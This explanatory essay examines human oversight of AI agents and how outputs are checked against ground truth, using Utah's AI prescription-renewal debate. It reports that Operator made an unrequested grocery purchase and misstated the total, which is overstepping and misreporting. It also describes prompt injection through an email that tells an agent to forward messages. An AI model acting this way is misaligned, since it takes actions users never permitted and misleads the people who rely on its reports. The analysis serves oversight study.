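# Running AI systems without human observation, and checking that their outputs are true

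## What running without observation means, and what a true output is

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system produces or does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Many systems now search, write, fill in forms and spend money with little oversight, while the person who gave the instruction does something else. People disagree about how much of this is safe. The disagreement is partly about whether someone needs to watch, and partly about whether that person could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

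Booking a flight raises both questions. Suppose a traveller tells an agent, which is an AI system with tools that let it act, to find the lowest fare for next Friday and buy the ticket. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company's current tool for such jobs works in a browser on a remote computer and continues after the user closes the laptop. OpenAI designed it to stop and ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, so the user has to look only at that point. Checking that the fare is the lowest is harder. If the confirmation request lists a fare of $240, the user can't tell from it whether another site had a seat for $210. OpenAI tells users to check the result and its sources before relying on it, which for a lowest fare means redoing much of the search.

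### Degrees of observation

Four arrangements cover most cases, from the closest watch to none at all.

| Arrangement | When a person looks | The ticket purchase | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Before the output or action takes effect | The agent shows the fare and waits for a yes | The purchase itself |
| Live supervision | While the system acts | The traveller watches the browser and can halt it | Whatever has not happened yet |
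| Review after the fact | Afterwards, at everything or at a sample | An employer's travel office reads the receipts on Monday | The next mistake, and this one if the ticket is refundable |
| Unobserved operation | Never, unless someone complains or harm appears | Nobody looks until the traveller reaches the gate on the wrong day | Nothing |

Practitioners often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", but they use the terms loosely. According to a report on Mondaq, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey, speaking at a London conference in September 2026, used "human in command" for an agent that takes no binding action without sign-off, and "in the loop" for a person who redirects the agent while it works. Two firms that both promise a human in the loop may therefore mean different things.

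Engineers have older scales for a related question, how much a machine does by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels now standard for self-driving cars. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues proposed five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent turns to an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

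Autonomy is distinct from observation. An agent at the "observer" level has the same design whether someone reads its activity all day or nobody does. The scale describes what the user is able to do, while the table above describes what a person actually does.

This is also why a log that nobody reads is not observation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, splits monitoring into three steps. The information has to be available to the overseer, who then has to notice the part that matters and interpret it correctly. A log completes the first step at most, and some logs leave out information the overseer needs. On *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product it has since withdrawn, OpenAI warned business customers that their compliance logs would contain conversations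 involving agent tasks but not the agent's individual actions, so an auditor could have read every line without seeing what the agent clicked.

The same system can also belong in several places in the table at once. OpenAI's cloud browser separates permission to visit websites from approval of consequential actions. A user can let the agent open any site without asking (OpenAI advises against it), so that it reads unobserved but still requests approval before each payment.

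Anthropic takes a different approach in Claude in Chrome, which lets its model Claude operate a web browser. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the manual mode, Claude pauses for approval before each action, although in an older version of the panel the user approves a whole plan at the start and Claude then works alone within it except at sensitive steps. In the automatic mode, an AI safety check reviews every action before it happens, blocks what it classes as unsafe and only sometimes hands the decision to the user, so most actions are not observed by a person. In the third mode, Claude acts without pausing for approval and without an automatic check. In all three modes, granting an authorisation requires the user's explicit permission and Claude may not make purchases, so the traveller would have to buy the ticket even if Claude found the fare.

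Such mixtures seem to be common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Four browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Five of the 30 products offered a "watch mode" for live supervision of critical actions. Twelve gave users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. These counts come from documentation, not tests, so a product may do more or less than its developer discloses.

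### Why fluent text can be false

The system that searches for the fare is built around a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, typically by having it predict each next word, and it then writes by producing likely continuations. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, gives the example of a sentence about the year in which the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. If the model fills in 1776, the context has brought up a fact from the training text. When the context isn't enough to bring up a fact, the same procedure still produces a continuation that reads equally well but may be untrue.

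In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The paper then shows that such errors would appear even if every sentence in the training text were true.

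The argument turns writing into a sorting problem. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Make a test set that is half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half errors picked at random. Now use the model as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv for the share of the test set that this sorter gets wrong ("iiv" is for "is it valid"), and err for the share of the model's own output that is false. Then

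err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small wherever wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability of those statements in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this gap is small after ordinary training. With both terms small, what remains is roughly twice the sorting error. The model gives real probability to any false statement that passes the sorter, so it will sometimes write that statement. And when the model gives true statements too little probability, the missing probability goes mostly to false ones, because there are so many more of them.

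For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the bound can be calculated from the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20%, a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, so falsehood isn't inevitable for every possible system. But that model would be a poor model of language, and the theorem is about models that fit their training text well.

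Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune their models to such tests reward guessing.

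Definitions of "agent" differ, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most systems called agents are not fully autonomous. Staufer and colleagues counted a system as an agent only if it could work with little human input, pursue a general goal through at least three tool calls of its own, make changes on a computer, and handle tasks that the instruction leaves partly open. An agent that looks up a fare takes the number from a web page rather than from its training, so it does not have to recall the fare correctly, but it can misread the page. A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent may do harm directly by taking a wrong action.

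### True, correct, to specification, honest

In February 2025, a writer for The Washington Post (2025) testing Operator, an early OpenAI agent, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could get delivered. He had logged it in to grocery services that held his card details. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved to another service, and the writer walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got a card alert on his phone. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. The total was $31.43 with the tip and fees, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

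An output is true when it agrees with the ground truth, which is the fact, measurement, outcome or agreed answer that someone judges it against. Here the ground truth was the charge on the card, and the reported total was false because it did not match that charge.

The purchase was a wrong action, and it would have been just as wrong if Operator had reported the price of the eggs exactly. An action is correct when it does what the person wanted and permitted, in the actual circumstances.

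It isn't entirely clear whether the result met its specification, the written statement of what a task is supposed to achieve. The writer asked for the cheapest delivered dozen. The first shop had a $20 minimum, so its cheaper eggs might not have made the order much cheaper, and the published account doesn't settle it. But the instruction plainly did not tell the agent to buy anything. An agent can also follow an instruction exactly and produce a bad result because the instruction itself is at fault. For example, an agent asked for the lowest fare on Friday might book the traveller a trip with two changes that arrives at three in the morning.

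Honesty is separate from truth, because an honest output matches what the system has represented as true, whether or not it is true. The Post's writer thought that the checkout screen had probably hidden some of the fees from Operator. If so, $19.68 was an honest report of a misreading. When he asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, it reported one at $13 a month, but it had misread "-$13", the saving compared with his existing plan. A made-up birthday is a worse case for honesty if the system has some internal sign of its own uncertainty and still states the date flatly. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence of such signs from earlier work, in which a model's internal activity, and its answers to questions about its own answers, helped to predict whether it was right. These signals don't provide a readable list of what the system takes to be true, so honesty is usually harder to check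 than truth.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the agent's safeguards, and such a prompt should have prevented this purchase. The company told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of those safeguards. As a result, Operator ran without observation for this one purchase until the bank's alert arrived.

### What oversight asks of the overseer

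That alert was not oversight under the Dagstuhl group's definition either. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate effort to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Because it must be deliberate, an organisation has to assign someone to do it and train them, and finding a problem by luck doesn't count.

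Oversight in this sense can happen after the fact, provided that somebody actually does the review and can change something as a result. The group distinguishes three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, developers watch results over weeks and retrain the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce rules and contracts.

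The overseer needs the right information, the skill to notice what matters in it, and enough understanding of the task to see that an answer is wrong. The overseer also needs authority to act, and an available intervention whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks at that moment. A stop button is the simplest example, and Staufer and colleagues found four agents that ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Sterz and colleagues add that overseers must be willing to do the work and in control of themselves, which an exhausted overseer may not be. The Dagstuhl group builds on their paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024).

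Time is the requirement organisations can most easily overlook. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and the analysis qualitative, so they are better evidence of how such work feels than of how many errors get through. But a reviewer with 15 seconds per answer could easily develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

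The traveller with a confirmation request on a phone screen has the authority to refuse, a button to do it with, and probably enough time. But the traveller lacks the knowledge to decide well, because the request doesn't show the fares that the agent never found. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of control" when people are responsible for a system but can't prevent harm, and the traveller is in a mild version of that position. They also accept that some systems will not meet the conditions at all. Where many agents interact, they write, real-time oversight may be infeasible, and limits built in before deployment may have to partly take its place. They list as an open question what to do where no meaningful oversight is achievable.

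## Four views on how much human checking AI needs

In January 2026 the state of Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, renew some prescriptions with an AI system. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the plan covers 190 common drugs, and that doctors review the first renewals in each category before the system handles the rest alone, apart from random checks. Renewing a prescription for a tablet that a patient has taken for years is about as routine as medicine gets, but two parts of the state's government still disagreed over the plan. Their dispute included most of the arguments that people make for and against human checking in other fields.

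Many doctors hold that a qualified person must approve each consequential output. Anthropic wants people to supervise agents and be able to intervene, without having to approve every action. Doctronic's founders want to remove the doctor from routine prescription renewals once the system has shown that it performs as well as a doctor. Some researchers who study how institutions use such tools think that a person reviewing the output at the end often can't correct for a bad tool, so the institution should have to justify using the tool first.

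### A qualified person approves each consequential output

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by eight physicians and three physician assistants. Their central premise is that a renewal is a new clinical decision, even though it looks like a repeat of an old one. Someone has to ask whether the dose still fits, whether the drug still works or is causing side effects, and whether the patient has started another medicine that interacts with it. Otherwise, the Board argued, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

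Alan Smith, who chairs the Board, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The prescription on file is the same as before, but it may no longer be right for the patient. Smith said that when he sees people after six months, their history or situation has often changed.

A questionnaire could ask about ulcers, so the argument works only if a trained person notices things a questionnaire misses. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that routine care takes the ability "to recognize when something isn't routine at all." If he is right, nobody can safely sort renewals into easy and hard ones beforehand, because the sorting is the skilled part of the job. Having the system pass hard cases to a doctor would not help much, since it would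 first have to identify them.

Whyte also argued that even a small error rate can do real harm when a system handles many patients, and that physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions. When a doctor signs, the patient can hold a named person to account, and that person can lose their licence. The American College of Physicians (2026), whose members include 163,000 internists, specialists and medical students, wrote to the Board in June to support preserving physician oversight.

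In reply, a Doctronic spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare, for its article *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, that physicians were overseeing every prescription in the first phase. So the Board was objecting to a programme that already had approval before action. Perhaps it had the later phases in mind, or perhaps its members think that a doctor who looks over an AI system's recommendation is not doing the reassessment they describe. The letter doesn't make clear which. The difference matters to anyone who holds this view, because if a quick look counts as approval, the requirement takes little effort and may achieve little, but if only a full reassessment counts, it takes nearly as much work as having no AI system.

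*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument for keeping people in control. All four writers worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper sorts systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program prints what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between two branches that a programmer wrote. At the third, it picks which tool to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, it also decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code.

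They then examined how 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, are affected as the level of autonomy rises. For some, including efficiency and assistance to the user, both benefits and risks grow. For safety, security and privacy, they found that the risks grow. One reason is that individually harmless steps can combine into something harmful. Another is that an agent that writes and runs its own code can open security holes that no developer foresaw. They draw the line at the top level because, below it, developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would offset its risks.

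This is an analysis of concepts, product descriptions and earlier research, not a count of accidents. Mitchell and her co-authors also ask for less than the Board does, and they don't ask a person to approve every output. They object to agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but accept "semi-autonomous" systems over which people keep some control. Their distinction has become harder to apply because ordinary coding agents now routinely write and run code. Whether such an agent is fully autonomous in their sense depends on how firmly its constraints hold.

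Their closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when American military computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared different warning systems and found that there was no attack. The example supports having a person between the machine and the act. But those people could check the alarm against other systems, and a person with only one screen would have been little protection. The example also concerned a single decision, so grave that almost any delay short of the missiles' arrival was worth it. The case for waiting until a person has checked is much weaker for a prescription for blood-pressure tablets.

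### People supervise and can step in

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) makes a developer's case for looser control, starting from what an agent is for. Someone who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip wants it to read each photo, find the amount and vendor, categorize the expense and submit it. If the person has to approve each step for every receipt, they may as well do it themselves.

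Requiring a person to approve every action also works less well than it sounds. Anthropic says that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out the requests. If they click yes without reading, nobody has checked the action. A rule that requires more approvals can therefore produce less scrutiny, so it matters which actions people are asked to review.

Anthropic focuses human checking on the plan and on the actions that matter most. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, Plan Mode shows the user what the agent intends to do. The user can edit the plan before approving it as a whole, and can still intervene while the agent carries it out. Anthropic finds that users tend to want to judge the strategy rather than each step. Users of its other products can set permissions for particular actions in advance. For example, a user might always let Claude read their calendar but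 require approval before it sends an invitation.

The next premise is that the agent can tell when it needs a person. Suppose the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, and the agent doesn't know the limit or what other rules apply. It could guess, or it could ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy. An agent that never asks will sometimes confidently do the wrong thing, but asking about everything would make it useless. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations like this and reinforces the choice to pause. It describes getting agents to pursue the right goals in the way users want as one of the harder unsolved problems.

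Finally, the damage has to be containable when the agent and the user both miss something. Anthropic describes an agent as having four parts: the model, the instructions and limits around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it works in. Safeguards can go in each part. For example, an agent without access to the payment system can't pay the wrong person, even if it reasons badly.

This view is more than a weaker version of the doctors' demand because it adds the claim that attention runs out, so a person should approve fewer things and check each one more carefully. This is persuasive for a programmer whose agent edits files in a copy of a project, because a bad edit is easy to reverse.

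The argument is less persuasive when an agent's actions depart from the approved plan. Anthropic itself discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent with an approved plan to search an inbox might open an email containing instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The user had no reason to object to the plan, and unless a permission blocks the forwarding, they can stop it only if they are watching at that moment. Anthropic says that even its combined defences are no guarantee, and asks customers to think carefully about what access they grant. It also admits that the work becomes harder to follow when an agent hands parts of it to other agents that run in parallel.

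Anthropic sells these agents, and looser supervision makes them more valuable. That is a reason to examine the premises about plans, pauses and containment one by one, but not to think they are false. Some may be true when agents write code but not when they handle money, or the reverse.

### No person where the system does as well

Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, who founded Doctronic, start their argument with patients who never get to see a doctor. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports their reasoning. Failure to take medicines as prescribed causes more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs in the United States, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Pavelle says that failure to get a renewal is thought to account for about 30% of that, and that the problem affects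 poor, rural and older people most. On those figures, missed renewals would cost some $30 billion a year. If so, requiring a doctor's visit itself causes harm, and a safety rule based only on the AI system's errors doesn't account for it.

The founders add that most renewals carry little risk, because the patient has already taken the drug. If a system can handle these, physicians have more time for patients whose cases need judgment. Pavelle told Nolan that a prescription is almost always waiting at the pharmacy less than 30 minutes after the conversation starts.

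The argument depends on a comparison with current practice, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made in a memorandum of 6 May. The office was considering whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record before renewing any prescription. It agreed that the full record helps, because it holds laboratory results, new diagnoses and notes from hospital stays, while the pharmacy data that Doctronic uses show little more than which drugs the patient collected. But the office then asked what doctors and pharmacists look at when they renew a prescription today.

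The office argued that clinicians often review little before renewing a prescription. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests and pays limited attention to each patient's recent tests, though the office admits that precise national data are lacking. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see. Utah already lets pharmacists give emergency refills of non-controlled drugs without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring Doctronic to have the full record would hold it to a standard that several ordinary ways of renewing a prescription don't meet.

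This is the strongest part of the case because it compares the AI system with the care people actually get rather than with an ideal doctor. A clinician who spends a few seconds on each request may add little. For someone with no regular doctor, the alternative may be running out of tablets. The office cites estimates that about 10% to 25% of adults nationally, and 22% in Utah, have no primary care provider.

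The comparison is incomplete, however. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist talks to the customer and may remember them. Nobody does either in a text conversation with an AI system. The office concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals treat. Every channel on the office's list also still has a person in it, so the list shows that people often decide with little information, but it does not show that a person makes no difference.

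This view also requires a way to identify the safe cases, and the office relied on the drug list for this. It argued that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record would matter most, including those that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet later in the same memorandum, the office proposed removing the heart drug flecainide from the list. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners should have current laboratory values on file before a refill, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. These precautions are sensible, but they suggest that the list did not correctly identify the safe cases when the programme began. On records, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or take a free video appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

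A further premise often appears in arguments for removing people, namely that a human check can make results worse. Doctronic's founders don't rely on it in these accounts, but the arithmetic is simple. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let c be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and f the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Assume that the reviewer puts right every error they catch, and turns every correct output they reject into a wrong one. The share of wrong results after review is then

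e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

Review makes things worse when the reviewer rejects more correct outputs than incorrect ones. For example, if a system is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, review does net harm if the reviewer wrongly rejects more than about one in 200 correct outputs. This threshold falls as the system becomes more accurate.

The formula counts all errors equally, but in medicine some do more harm than others. Wrongly refusing a renewal may cause a delay and a phone call, while wrongly granting one may cause a bleeding ulcer. If the second error is a hundred times worse, a reviewer who increases the total number of errors may still be well worth having. Advocates of removing the reviewer therefore have to show that the system does as well at avoiding serious errors, and its overall rate of agreement with doctors isn't enough to show this.

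They also need someone to take responsibility, as a doctor would, when things go wrong. The founders told Nolan that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for the AI system, which holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. But the Utah office found that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office asked Doctronic to delete the disclaimer and not to apply the cap to renewals.

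N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, thinks the task is neither very risky nor very impressive. He raised a different worry with Managed Healthcare Executive, that automatic renewal might become the default for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, while wealthier patients keep their doctors. His worry is compatible with the founders' argument that poor patients gain most, because a cheap service can be better than what patients have now and still give others a reason not to offer them more.

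### The institution justifies the tool first

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) disputes an assumption shared by the three views so far, that the main decision is whether to include a person in the process. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two faults in them. The first is that people are unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. They accept advice they should reject and override advice they should accept. Those who argue for removing people can use this finding as their premise about accuracy.

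The second fault, which follows from the first, is that a policy promising human oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let a program decide who gets a benefit can adopt it if an official makes the final decision. If the official can't correct the program, the public is subject to its mistakes but is falsely assured that someone will catch them. The vendor and the agency can both blame the official. On this argument, a useless check is worse than none, because without it people might have refused the tool.

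Green would require an agency to make its case before it adopts an algorithm, instead of afterward. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval. Green's scheme allows an algorithm to decide alone when the decision takes little discretion and the algorithm is highly trustworthy. He could agree with Doctronic's founders about automating such decisions, provided that they had made their case beforehand and in public.

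Besides its argument about renewals, the Utah Medical Licensing Board made a similar complaint. It learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and it wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals first. Utah had licensed clinicians review the drug list before launch and removed several drugs on their advice. But the office's long comparison with existing practice is dated four months after the agreement. Green's rule would have required something like it before the agreement, and the Board could have contested it while the state could still refuse.

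Green wrote about tools that give an official a score or a recommendation. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, extends the criticism to agents and draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A user who gives an agent a goal lets it decide how to do the task as well as carry it out, and the agent can go wrong at either step.

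In one of the laboratory's tests, researchers gave an agent films of fruit flies and asked it to compare how fast the flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used data from only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the agent's final figures fell within the permitted range and passed the test. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

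If they had looked only at the output, they would have approved it, and the next time the chosen fly might not have been typical. So Passi and Singh think someone must be able to check whether the method was sound, as well as whether the output is right. But checking the method can take a lot of work. They cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking the steps would have had to read 7,230 words.

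Their conditions for oversight resemble the Dagstuhl group's: knowledge of the system, the ability to see what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. The agents they observed mostly offer the chance to intervene, and sometimes control, because a confirmation box is easier to build than a usable account of the work. But a pause button doesn't much help users who can't tell when to press it. They risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures that other people's decisions helped cause, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash.

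Passi and Singh think human oversight of agents will always be necessary, because failure is a normal part of how agents work and better agents will only make it rarer. They want to shift more of the burden to builders and to the organisations that deploy agents. Builders should let users trace each part of a result back to the steps behind it. Organisations should settle in advance who may halt an agent, take away its access or demand its records, and should give those people the time and training to do it. This remedy is less radical than Green's, since an organisation could follow all of it without asking whether it should use the agent.

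Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine this criticism with the earlier warning against full autonomy. Two of the three wrote that warning, and the third co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so these works are not independent. The paper's new claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who mostly watches a machine work has fewer chances to weigh evidence or practise the underlying skill, and so becomes less able to judge the rare case that needs them.

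They also describe how this could reinforce itself. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version to win more approvals. That version produces confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next reviewer looks even less closely. They present this as a possible loop and don't claim to have observed a full cycle.

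They answer several objections. One is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent acts and asks its user to authorise the action, which is harder to keep up with. Another is that better training will give agents the right goals and make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that agents trained on people's approval inherit any flaws in those approvals. The reply about search engines is convincing for now, though people might learn the harder skill with practice.

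Mitchell and colleagues would keep human reviewers but not assume that they stay attentive. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output, and a reviewer who missed them would take a break or retrain. Reviewers would also regularly do the task without AI to keep their skills, and nobody would review work if they benefit from its approval. Mitchell and colleagues admit that some of this amounts to surveillance of workers, and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

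If both this argument and the 2025 paper are right, agents should not run without human control, but human control as companies now design it wears out the people who exercise it. Companies would then have to redesign the overseer's job or keep agents out of much of the work they now do.

### Where the views part

A person can hold one of these views about prescriptions and another about calendars. Whichever they hold, they need particular answers to six questions.

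| Question | A qualified person approves each output | People supervise and can step in | No person where the system does as well | The institution justifies the tool first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a truth to check against? | Yes, but it depends on the present case, and finding it takes trained judgment | Users know what they want and can recognise a bad plan or result | Yes, for a definable class of routine tasks | Sometimes, but a right answer can hide a wrong method |
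| Do people catch errors? | Yes, if they are qualified and examine each case | Yes, if they look at plans and a few important actions instead of every step | Too seldom to repay the delay and the correct outputs they reject | Not reliably under present conditions, whatever the policy says |
| Can machines check? | They can help, but can't tell when a routine case has stopped being routine | Well enough to block many bad actions and to know when to ask | Well enough to pass the hard cases to a person | Only where the check takes no judgment, and an agent's account of its own work is not a check |
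| Does a record carry forward? | No, because the next patient may differ | Far enough to loosen permissions, but not to give up the power to stop | Yes, while the tasks and the system stay much the same | Only for the use that the institution examined, and a good record can make people careless |
| Can someone stop harm in time? | Only before the action takes effect | Usually, while the agent works, and limits on access contain the rest | Often enough, and waiting for a person does harm too | Often not the person watching, so the limits must come earlier |
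| Who answers for mistakes? | The professional who approved | The user for what they permit, the developer for the safeguards | The company that runs the system | The institution that chose the tool and the company that built it |

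## What an output can be checked against

When OpenAI's agent Operator misreported what it had paid for a dozen eggs, the charge on the writer's card showed the error within minutes. Few outputs can be checked that quickly. Some can't be checked for years, and for others the best available check is a specialist's opinion.

| Ground truth | Delay | Cost of a check | A question it can settle | A question it can't settle |
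|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement or record | Seconds to days | Low, if the record already exists | Did the agent report the right total? | Did the user want the purchase? |
| A later outcome | Months to years | Low to record, but mistakes do their damage first | Did this borrower repay? | Would a refused applicant have repaid? |
| A proof or program run | Seconds to hours | Low to run, often high to prepare | Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | Is this the statement that somebody wanted proved? |
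| Expert judgement | Hours to months | High | Does this written argument have a gap? | Will the result matter in ten years? |
| Agreement among models | Seconds to minutes | Low | Is at least one of two conflicting answers wrong? | Is a unanimous answer right? |

### Records and measurements

A record is usually the easiest thing to check an output against because it already exists. A program can compare ten thousand reported totals with ten thousand card charges overnight without anyone reading them. Where the record is reliable, this strengthens the case for removing people from routine work.

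Often, though, the record is a stand-in for what people care about. The pharmacy data behind Doctronic's renewals can't show whether a patient took the tablets. Diagnoses in medical records can also be biased. If doctors miss a disease more often in women than in men, an AI system that misses it in the same women will look accurate against the records. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that such data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased diagnosis. Finding out almost always takes experts and may take a dedicated study.

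Records can also be incomplete. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that the model GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found published papers that Bloom didn't know about, so the mathematics could be correct without being new.

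### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank that wants to know whether an AI system picks good borrowers has to wait for them to repay or default. The bank can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, because they got no loan.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty using the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants.

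Suppose a bank lent to 600 of its 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 defaulted (5%). A new system would approve the same 600 people plus 100 whom the bank refused. Its default rate would be 4.3% if all 100 repaid and 18.6% if none did, and the bank's records can't narrow that range without a further assumption.

It may be wrong to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same income and debts, because a loan officer may have refused someone for a reason that isn't in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded information makes evaluations misleading. Some refused applicants also have no similar approved applicant to be compared with. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the people whom human decision-makers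 find easiest to refuse never appear in the outcome data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way around part of the problem, which works if cases reach decision-makers at random, so that each sees similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 70. A researcher can remove the 20 defendants the algorithm rates as riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, then compare how many of the other 70 failed to appear with the stricter judge's count. The method gives no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

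Doctors who want to approve every prescription argue that they notice things the file leaves out, but noticing more doesn't guarantee better decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) and concluded that judges appear to respond to noise as if it were signal.

Human checking creates the same gap in the data. When a doctor rejects a prescription renewal or a user halts an agent, often nobody learns whether the action would have done harm. This makes a reviewer's false alarm rate hard to measure, and without that rate nobody can calculate whether the reviewer helps. An institution can fill the gap by letting through a random sample of the cases it would normally refuse. A bank can do this if it can absorb the losses from bad loans, but a clinic can hardly do it with blood thinners because a wrong approval could seriously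 injure a patient.

A company that wants to remove the reviewer because its system "does as well" often can't prove that from past records, so somebody has to design a trial and decide that the trial's risks are acceptable. This supports Green's view that institutions should justify a tool before they adopt it.

### Proofs, program runs and votes

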